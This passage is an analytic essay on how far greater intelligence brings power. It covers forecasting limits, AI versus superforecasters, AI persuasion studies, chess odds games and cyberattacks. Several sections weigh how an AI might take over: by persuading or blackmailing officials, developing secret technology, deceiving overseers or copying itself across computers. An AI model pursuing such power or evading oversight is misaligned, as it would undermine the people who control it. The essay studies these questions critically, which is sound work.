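Even the cleverest forecaster can score at most 0.04 better than someone who knows nothing about the coin and says 50 percent, and at most 0.01 better than someone who says 60 percent.

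How much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can observe. If half the coins in a bag land heads 90 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent, a forecaster who can't tell them apart does best by giving every coin a 70 percent chance of heads, for an average squared error of 0.21. If each coin carries a mark that shows its type, a forecaster who reads the mark can lower the error to 0.17. Without the mark, no amount of thought could remove that 0.04 of error.

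The remaining 0.17 looks like pure chance, but a tossed coin obeys the laws of mechanics, and a fast enough camera might record its speed and spin well enough to predict how it lands. By contrast, as far as physicists know, no measurement would reveal when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Forecasts can therefore fail because of real chance or because nobody took the right measurement. They can also fail because of chaos, where differences too small to measure grow until they decide the outcome. (Calculations that would take too long are a separate obstacle.)

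### The forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially, so after a time t it is e^(ct) times as large, where c is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless once the error exceeds what we can tolerate. The time until then is the forecast horizon:

T = (1/c) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

Because of the logarithm, a thousandfold better measurement extends the prediction by only a fixed amount, ln(1,000)/c. If errors double every day, that is about ten days. Improving the measurement another thousandfold, to a million times better than the original, adds about ten more days.

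In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that moves without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. Because the disks are curved, two balls that arrive on slightly different paths leave in slightly different directions, and the gap between them widens until the next collision. Heninger calculates that the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to make the ball miss a disk it should have hit in the centre.

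By the same arithmetic, someone who could place the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre could predict about five bounces. Improving that precision 100,000-fold, to the width of an atom, would add only seven more bounces.

Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics forbids any greater precision is an overstatement. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle would allow a precision of roughly 10^−17 metres, ten million times finer than an atom, although the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would prevent this in practice. Even that precision would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

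Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that even a mind with unlimited computing power could perform some tasks only to a low standard. They accept that on many other tasks there is plenty of room to do better than people. They also note that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable when its details are not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a given day ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Even statistical predictions fail if the system's general pattern changes unpredictably.

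### Control instead of prediction

Heninger explains how people can be very good at pinball. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

Heninger treats this as a way to cope with limits on prediction, but some readers took it as an objection to his argument. One reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied on the forum LessWrong that control usually means avoiding situations that demand genius. In the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, another reader suggested that people with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

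Frequent correction can also replace long-range prediction. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, she would need to predict only one bounce ahead, and an error of 2 millimetres would grow to just 1 centimetre before her next nudge. The same principle kept the X-29, an experimental American jet of the 1980s, in the air. It was too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, but its computers adjusted the controls up to 40 times a second, so they didn't have to predict where the air would push it a minute later.

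A mind that can't predict a system may still be able to control it or prepare for what it might do, so unpredictability alone doesn't imply powerlessness. But control requires acting on the system quickly and strongly enough, and nobody can do that to a hurricane. Preparing for every possibility also costs money. A town that doesn't know which year will bring a flood can build a wall, but it has to pay for it even if no flood comes. Limits on prediction therefore still reduce what a superintelligence could achieve, by an amount that depends on how much control it has.

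### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have argued for sixty years about how far ahead weather can be predicted. The usual answer is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

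Edward Lorenz gave a stronger argument in 1969. He proposed that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large weather systems, and then spread from the eddies to the larger systems. Each further reduction in the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less. If the first improvement in measurement adds four days, the second adds two, the third adds one, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total will never exceed eight days. Under the formula for T, better measurements could extend the forecast without limit.

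The exact limit of weather forecasting is uncertain. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that measuring the atmosphere's current state ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors levelled off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them.

Machine learning has since improved forecasts within that range. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs trained on about 40 years of past weather now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures up to two weeks ahead, using a small fraction of the computing power. Neural networks can do this with so little data because they learn general patterns from days that differ from today. An earlier estimate that this kind of forecasting would need 10^30 years of data applied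 only to the method of searching the records for a day almost identical to today.

These programs do not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this partly explains their accuracy. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so a program learns how those motions affect large weather systems on average without inheriting their errors. Huawei's Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward by different intervals. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps did so for 2.0 days. With the shorter steps, errors grew more like they do in physics-based models, but that version also took 24 times as many steps, each of which could add an error.

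AI models have been much less successful beyond two weeks. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading models for a simulated year and found that some became unstable, drifted away from realistic weather or stopped following the seasonal cycle. Forecasts can extend further if they are less detailed. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) tested a model that ignores fine details and predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It roughly matched the leading European physics-based system, and outperformed it on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

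Vonich and Hakim claimed that detailed forecasts could also reach much further. They took GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, and repeatedly adjusted its starting description of the atmosphere to make its forecast match what had happened. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and retained some detectable skill for 33 days.

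Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the outcome to choose the starting point. They might still show that a sufficiently accurate description of today's atmosphere is enough to predict the weather a month ahead. But adjusting the starting points might have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting points into Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

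Vonich and Hakim's next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), made this second explanation more likely. They left the starting description alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known outcome. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent they got by adjusting the starting description, so a good fit isn't enough to establish whether the correction describes the real atmosphere. Using a separate correction for each day reduced the error by 87 percent, but this more flexible method could also fit accidents of one particular ten-day stretch of weather. They now say this possibility "raises uncertainty" about their earlier 30-day result.

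So the two-week limit is an estimate that could be wrong. But even if the limit were 30 days, a perfect forecaster could predict the weather only two or three weeks further ahead than today's models, and much of that gain would have to come from better measurements of the atmosphere.

### Lives and societies

It is harder to say whether chaos limits predictions about people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether a whole brain amplifies atomic noise into different decisions. Researchers can instead give many people the same data about human lives and see how well anyone can predict what happens next in those lives.

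*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred co-authors, describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Teams received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. They then had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

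Of the teams that took part, 160 submitted valid predictions. Salganik and his co-authors scored them by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of guessing the average)

On the R² scale, a perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert.

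The teams used very different methods but tended to make large errors about the same families. This suggests that the data lacked the information needed to predict those families' outcomes, though the teams may also have had too few families, about 2,100, to learn how thousands of variables affect a life.

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to investigate the failure. They distinguish irreducible error from learning error, which arises when a method has too few examples or uses them badly. Irreducible error can come from events after the last survey, facts the survey missed, and answers too crude to capture what mattered. A more intelligent mind with the same survey data could reduce the learning error, but it still wouldn't know about a death in the family the following year. Asking better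 questions, or asking them more often, might improve predictions more than any new algorithm.

The challenge shows that thousands of facts about a person can contain surprisingly little information about that person's future. It doesn't establish a limit on prediction in general, because a superintelligence might have much richer data than these surveys, such as years of someone's messages.

Large groups can be more predictable than their members. If each of 10,000 people independently has a 1 percent chance of dying this year, an insurer can't predict who will die, but can expect about 100 deaths, usually between 90 and 110. The calculation fails when a single cause affects everybody, as in a pandemic. Wars and elections are also hard to predict, because a few people's decisions can change them and people react to forecasts.

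### AI against the best human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor turned these doubts into a prediction in an essay of 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They had particularly in mind teams of people with simple automated tools. Their reason was that such events have a high irreducible error, and that human performance is already close to the limit. (They made a similar prediction about persuasion.)

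Ordinary people are not close to the limit of what can be predicted. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, could distinguish what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill therefore improves predictions a great deal up to the superforecasters' level, and the dispute is about how much further improvement greater skill would bring.

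Early comparisons favoured human forecasters over AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems with its professional forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the professionals led by 11.3 points on the platform's scoring scale in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

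By July, the gap had almost disappeared on another test, ForecastBench. Its questions are about events that have not yet happened, so no AI can have learned the answers in training. Half come from databases of figures such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the typical superforecaster on market questions. Its comparison with superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to think that either was better, though they didn't prove the two equal.

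Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are serious. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them mostly alone, with little chance to revise them. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which make better forecasts than individuals, and update their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment adds that many of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike the new geopolitical problems its clients bring. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself warned that its human baseline was becoming less reliable, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

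Both the people and most of the AI systems saw a recent market price with each market question, so a system could do well by copying that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price would have. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found none that clearly did better.

The scores were also very close. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. On the market questions, Dominus reports that copying the market price scored 70.9, the superforecasters 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Half of these questions had a market price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100, so there was little left to predict. If one forecaster gives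 an event a 92 percent chance, another is certain of it, and it happens, their Brier scores differ by only 0.006.

On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth against human forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had forecast such things as the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and new restrictions on data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, estimated that building it took him less than 150 hours and about $2,000.

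This result avoids the problem of the old human baseline, but the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the contest covered only four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an article in the newsletter Telling the Future whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such wins to "exhibition results". The money that some developers have made on prediction markets is even weaker evidence. The Hindustan Times reports that a Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but among many thousands of traders, a few will have spectacular results by luck.

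Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. AI appears to have caught up with individual superforecasters on short-term questions about many subjects, but nobody has shown that it clearly outperforms trained teams on geopolitics. The prediction is less secure than it was a year earlier, when professionals comfortably beat AI.

### What would refute the prediction

A fair test would compare AI with a current team of superforecasters who can discuss the questions, use simple software and revise their forecasts as often as the AI does. Both sides should have the same public information and make some forecasts without seeing a market price, since otherwise a tie might mean only that both had copied the price.

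The questions should cover elections, wars, sanctions and treaties, include events with few precedents, and extend over a year or more. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasts that span years. AI systems good enough to test this have not existed for long.

Some questions should also be conditional, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Governments need such forecasts to choose between policies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts thought they were still behind the best superforecasters. Ordinary questions would be enough to refute the prediction, but conditional ones would show whether better forecasts could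 guide decisions.

The word "meaningfully" also needs a number. On 57 market questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, by Dominus's calculation. If AI beat a good human team by a similar margin, about 0.02, it would be hard to call the difference meaningless. If the gap between their scores typically varies by 0.1 from one question to the next, a test would need about 200 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of 0.02. In practice it would need more, because a single war can decide many questions at once.

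Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by political experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies. This comparison is more relevant than share prices, but the expert forecasts cover only six main events, far too few to settle the question.

A clear win for AI would show that human teams had been further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. A tie would be harder to interpret, because AI might have reached the limit or might still be improving. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find its true probability. But if successive systems with different designs and much more computing power all stopped improving at about the same score, probably nobody with the same information could reduce the remaining error.

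## How much power over people and opponents does greater intelligence give?

Greater intelligence might bring power even where it adds little to forecasting. A politician doesn't have to predict an election if she can persuade enough people to vote for her. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be extremely good at strategy and persuasion. Sceptics reply that intelligence is only one source of power, and that the cleverest people rarely rule the rest.

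### Why the cleverest people don't rule

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed since prehistoric times, but people can now alter the planet's climate, and they attribute this power to better knowledge and tools. They expect AI to keep becoming more capable but think people can prevent it from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

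Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average modern American. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because other people built up inventions and institutions over many generations. Grace concludes that an AI twice as clever as any person could buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, but would not get technology twice as good. She adds that when the mathematician John von Neumann joined the Manhattan Project, he did not reduce several years of work to an afternoon.

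This is a good argument against the idea that a single, slightly superhuman AI could take over the world. It is much weaker against superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because a system that meets their definition already matches a large organisation. Grace accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She also thinks they could probably take over if their combined abilities matched those of a million modern civilisations.

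Grace also argues that people can use AI themselves. An AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than a human with an image generator in late 2022. An AI that acts alone can use its abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool, but she thinks this matters mainly for quick, minor tasks. For example, someone good at mental arithmetic may spend less on groceries, but anyone can use a calculator before buying a house.

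Grace also points out that power depends on money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, a useful but not overwhelming advantage. If people refuse to let AI systems own property, vote or earn wages, the systems could remain weak however clever they are.

*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong essay criticizing Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees with them that the most powerful people are not the cleverest. But it argues that powerful people benefit from the intelligence of physicists by hiring them, and that an AI could hire people and other AIs. The AI Futures Project adds that AI can gain influence without legal rights, and cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Keeping AI out of politics would also require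 people to notice when it had paid, persuaded or blackmailed someone to act for it.

Both sides therefore agree that intelligence needs other resources to have much effect. They disagree about how easily a very intelligent system could acquire them, which depends on how good it is at specific tasks such as planning, persuading people and breaking into computers.

### Strategy over years

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that AI will have its smallest advantage in long-term strategy. They expect it to far surpass people at tasks with quick, clear results, but what happens over several years depends so much on chance that more calculation soon stops helping. Human leaders could also use AI for the short tasks and keep the long-term decisions. An AI with long-term plans of its own would have to beat those leaders at the kind of task where greater intelligence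 helps least.

This argument depends on a fairly stable boundary between short and long tasks. But in three years, AI progressed on METR's tests from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of about 12 hours. These are mostly software tasks with clear results, however. Good long-term results can also come from doing many short tasks well. A company that gets slightly better terms in each of a thousand negotiations will grow, even if nobody there can predict the market five years ahead.

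The psychologist Steven Pinker has a more basic objection. He sees intelligence as a set of mechanisms for solving particular problems, and objects to treating it as a magical potion that gives its owner more power with each dose. In his view, knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, which a faster algorithm can't replace. Pinker discussed this by email with the political commentator Richard Hanania, who had written about diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania suggested that arguments over IQ had led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence that runs across species and on to machines.

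Pinker is right that someone who predicts enormous power for AI should explain which abilities would produce it. But chess programs show that a narrow ability can still be decisive in its own field. His objection is therefore a reason to examine abilities separately, and researchers have measured some of them.

### Can AI out-persuade experts?

As with forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They thought humans were already close to the limit.

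The condition about self-interest excludes most experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that people lose nothing by telling a researcher they now believe a claim. They also discounted an earlier test in which AI models tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. They doubted that such results show whether AI could talk people into doing something dangerous.

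The best comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is a British study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

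The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points out of 100) |
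|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best online workers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI was on average.

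The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. Writing more had diminishing returns. The unrestricted AI wrote more than five times as many words per conversation as the restricted one and made three times as many checkable claims, but it moved opinion only about 40 percent further.

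The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. An AI may therefore persuade people without leaving them better informed.

These results help explain why earlier studies found that larger models were only slightly more persuasive. In a 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and other colleagues had 24 models of different sizes write single political messages. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and this small advantage came mostly from staying on topic and writing coherently. A later study of conversations, in *Science*, found that making a model ten times larger moved opinion by only about 1.6 more points, while special training and instructions could have larger effects. Both studies suggest that current AI persuades people like a very fast, well-informed advocate,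 with little sign of a deeper understanding of the listener that improves steadily with intelligence.

### Has the prediction failed?

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

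Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this kind of evidence in advance, since giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against anyone's interests. *AI is not normal technology* claims that their prediction is already failing. It cites a study in which GPT-4 won most of its debates with people when it had personal information about them, and several suicides linked to chatbots. The debates didn't require anyone to act against their own interests. The suicides involved terrible harm, but they don't show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a trained person, and the chatbot's part in each death is hard to establish.

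A quiz experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer to a test. Participants earned money for correct answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at talking them into wrong ones. But the stakes were small, and the human persuaders were online workers with no special training.

The prediction, as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, has therefore not failed yet, but their reason for it is weaker. If people were already close to the limit of persuasion, the AI could not have beaten world-class debaters by four points or more. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the AI won because it was faster, since they accept speed as a real human limitation. However, they also wrote that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and in these conversations it accounted for the AI's whole advantage.

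A better test would give participants something worth keeping, such as £100, and reward both an AI and experienced salespeople for talking them into a bad investment. The researchers could return the money afterwards. The salespeople should be able to work in teams and use simple software, as the prediction specifies, and some of the conversations should be spoken. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations between strangers and stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers, which may have slowed them down.

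### From one conversation to an election

Persuading someone in an experiment is much easier than gaining power over a country. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations disappeared within about five months.

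If 5 percent of voters had one such conversation ten months before an election, the electorate's average opinion would move by only about a tenth of a point. That could still decide a very close election, and repeated conversations might have a larger effect. But the campaign would first have to get millions of people to spend 14 minutes talking to its chatbot, and the participants in the experiments were paid volunteers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* gives similar reasons for thinking that people exaggerated AI's influence on the 2024 elections. Campaigns struggle to reach the voters they want, and people's personal and economic circumstances affect their votes more than AI-generated content does.

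Opponents will also use AI. If two sides have equally persuasive chatbots, much of the chatbots' influence may cancel out. The advantage would be greatest for a group that had a much better system than its rivals, or for a company that controlled the systems everyone used.

For a would-be ruler, persuading one general or one company's board could matter more than moving average public opinion by a point, and persuading the public may not be necessary. Nobody has measured how well AI can persuade generals or board members. They have advisers and strong reasons to be suspicious, but they also talk to AI at work.

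### Winning from behind at chess

Grace doubts that greater intelligence will overcome an opponent's greater resources. Chess allows a direct test, because a strong program can give odds, which means starting without one of its pieces. Between good players, an extra knight is normally enough to win easily.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, and its developers have made special versions for playing at odds. In May 2025, The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that one of them had beaten Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 points to 2 after starting without a knight. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives the results of all three of Nakamura's matches:

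| Leela's missing piece | Time for each player | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Bullet chess, usually a minute or two | Drawn |

By the Elo formula, Leela performed about 340 points better than Nakamura when it played without a knight and about 130 points better when it played without a rook. The comparison is rough because Leela ran on better hardware in the rook match and Nakamura moved first in eight of the 14 games.

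Leela also did well against other strong players when it started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that it won 18 of these games and lost 5. Against players with official titles, its results matched a rating of 2417, about the level of an international master. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some players with 90 to 92 percent lost. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) announced public challenges with larger handicaps, including one in which Leela starts without either knight.

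More time to think seems to help people against chess engines. According to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, a discussion among chess enthusiasts, an unnamed grandmaster lost by only 5.5 to 4.5 to the engine Leela, which started each game without one of its knights. Each player had 20 minutes, plus 5 seconds a move. At that point, nobody had won or even drawn a match against this version of Leela at any speed.

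Leela wins these games by making them difficult for people. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that finding the best moves matters much less at odds than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving up a couple more pawns. In the same discussion of Nakamura's matches, Kaufman describes Leela as choosing the trickiest move, which works against people but would probably work less well against another program. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who wasn't certain of the details, says the developers trained these versions against networks that imitate human players.

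### What a missing knight can and can't show

These matches show that skill can make up for a clear disadvantage in resources. They also show that the gap in skill needed to do so can develop without anyone noticing how large it is. Nakamura expected the missing rook to matter more than it did.

But the disadvantage is smaller than it looks. Chess players usually value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. If Leela starts without a knight, it has 8 percent less material than its opponent. The gap is 13 percent for a rook and 23 percent for a queen. A player with only a king can't win, because a lone king can't give checkmate. An AI that tried to seize power from humanity would start much closer to that position, since people own the computers it runs on.

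Leela has also practised the same game many times. A system that planned to seize power would have to succeed in a situation it had never encountered, against people who could change the rules, refuse to play or ask for help. On the other hand, an opponent in the real world can invent a new weapon, whereas both players in chess know every move the pieces can make.

Hidden information makes skill less reliable in the short run. In 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, winning about 15 big blinds (the game's standard compulsory bet) per 100 hands. If luck typically changes the result of each hand by 10 big blinds, Libratus would be ahead about 56 percent of the time after 100 hands and about 93 percent of the time after 10,000. A better mind can therefore expect to do well in business, where it makes many small decisions,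 but it could easily lose a single war.

Surprise can overcome enormous disadvantages. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, although Atahualpa had an army of many thousands. The Spaniards had steel weapons and horses, but they were not more intelligent than the Incas. The Incas had also just fought a civil war, and Atahualpa did not expect an attack. An AI might gain a similar advantage from a technology that nobody else knew about, but it would first have to develop that technology in secret.

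Having many opponents can help either side. If a secret plan depends on deceiving ten people, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of discovering it, the plan stays secret only 35 percent of the time. But if an attacker needs just one of ten people to make a mistake, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of making it, the attack succeeds 65 percent of the time.

Groups can also unite against whoever is winning. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, Meta's program Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games in 2022 and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than once. That is a strong result, but far from the dominance of chess programs. Cicero's opponents also didn't know that one of the players was an AI.

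### When opponents have AI too

Nakamura was not allowed to use a chess program. If he had used a copy of Leela to choose his moves, he would almost certainly have won with the extra knight. When both sides have equally good AI, greater resources decide the outcome again. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

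*AI is not normal technology* answers with the history of "centaur" chess, played by teams of people and programs. Garry Kasparov argued for years that such teams could beat the strongest program alone, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can hardly improve on a chess program's choices, and they attribute this to people being slower. The essay replies that speed can't explain every such gap. For example, it says progress in predicting protein shapes had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

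A person who follows a loyal AI's advice can be as powerful as the AI. One reader of Grace's essay objected that two AIs working together would beat a person working with an AI, because the person would slow the AI down. Grace thinks distrust will hold AI back, since people may prefer a human or a slightly less capable system if they can't be sure what a more capable AI will do. Competition could weaken that restraint, because a government that checks every decision may lose to one that doesn't when decisions have to be fast.

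Equal access to AI also matters. If one AI is as far ahead of all the others as Leela is ahead of Nakamura at chess, its opponents' AI systems won't protect them. Those opponents would be much safer if several groups had systems of similar strength and most of those systems did what their owners wanted.

### Breaking into computers

Skill turns into power especially quickly in computer security. An attacker can try thousands of ideas and find out at once which ones work. The attacker can then use a successful one against every machine that runs the same software, without needing anyone's trust or a factory.

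Government evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, have reported that AI models are rapidly getting better at finding weaknesses and attacking simulated networks. Real systems are vulnerable too, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face.

The AI Futures Project uses a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens to explain why current defences may not be enough. Mickens divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everybody else, and says that a good password will stop everybody else but nothing will stop Mossad. The project argues that ordinary security relies on attackers having limited resources and being unable to escape the police and courts, and that a hostile superintelligence might not face either restriction.

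Defenders also have some advantages. They can search their software for bugs before they release it, and a program that doesn't change has only a limited number of them. Suppose a program has 100 dangerous bugs, defenders repair 95, and an attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding each of the other five. The attacker then has about a 67 percent chance of finding at least one. If the defenders repair 99, that chance falls to 20 percent. AI could therefore make well-maintained software safer in the long run, while hospitals and small companies with old systems remain easy targets.

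A successful break-in also gives less lasting power than it first appears, because the owners can disconnect the machines, change the passwords and restore their data from backups. But they have to notice the attack first, and before they do, a skilled attacker can steal money or secrets or copy itself to other computers.

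## How much can thinking achieve without experiments and physical work?

A hacker can test an idea in seconds at almost no cost, but most attempts to change the world are slower. A cancer researcher may wait years to learn whether a drug works, and an engineer with a perfect design for a bridge still needs steel and people to build it. A superintelligence could think much faster, but it would face the same delays unless it found ways around them.

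### What intelligence has to work with

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots achieves little. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon.

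Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligence might do little better without a bigger accelerator. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic for any mind to predict much further ahead than people can. Fourth, people impose limits through laws and habits, which have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth limit is the laws of physics, which no system can break.

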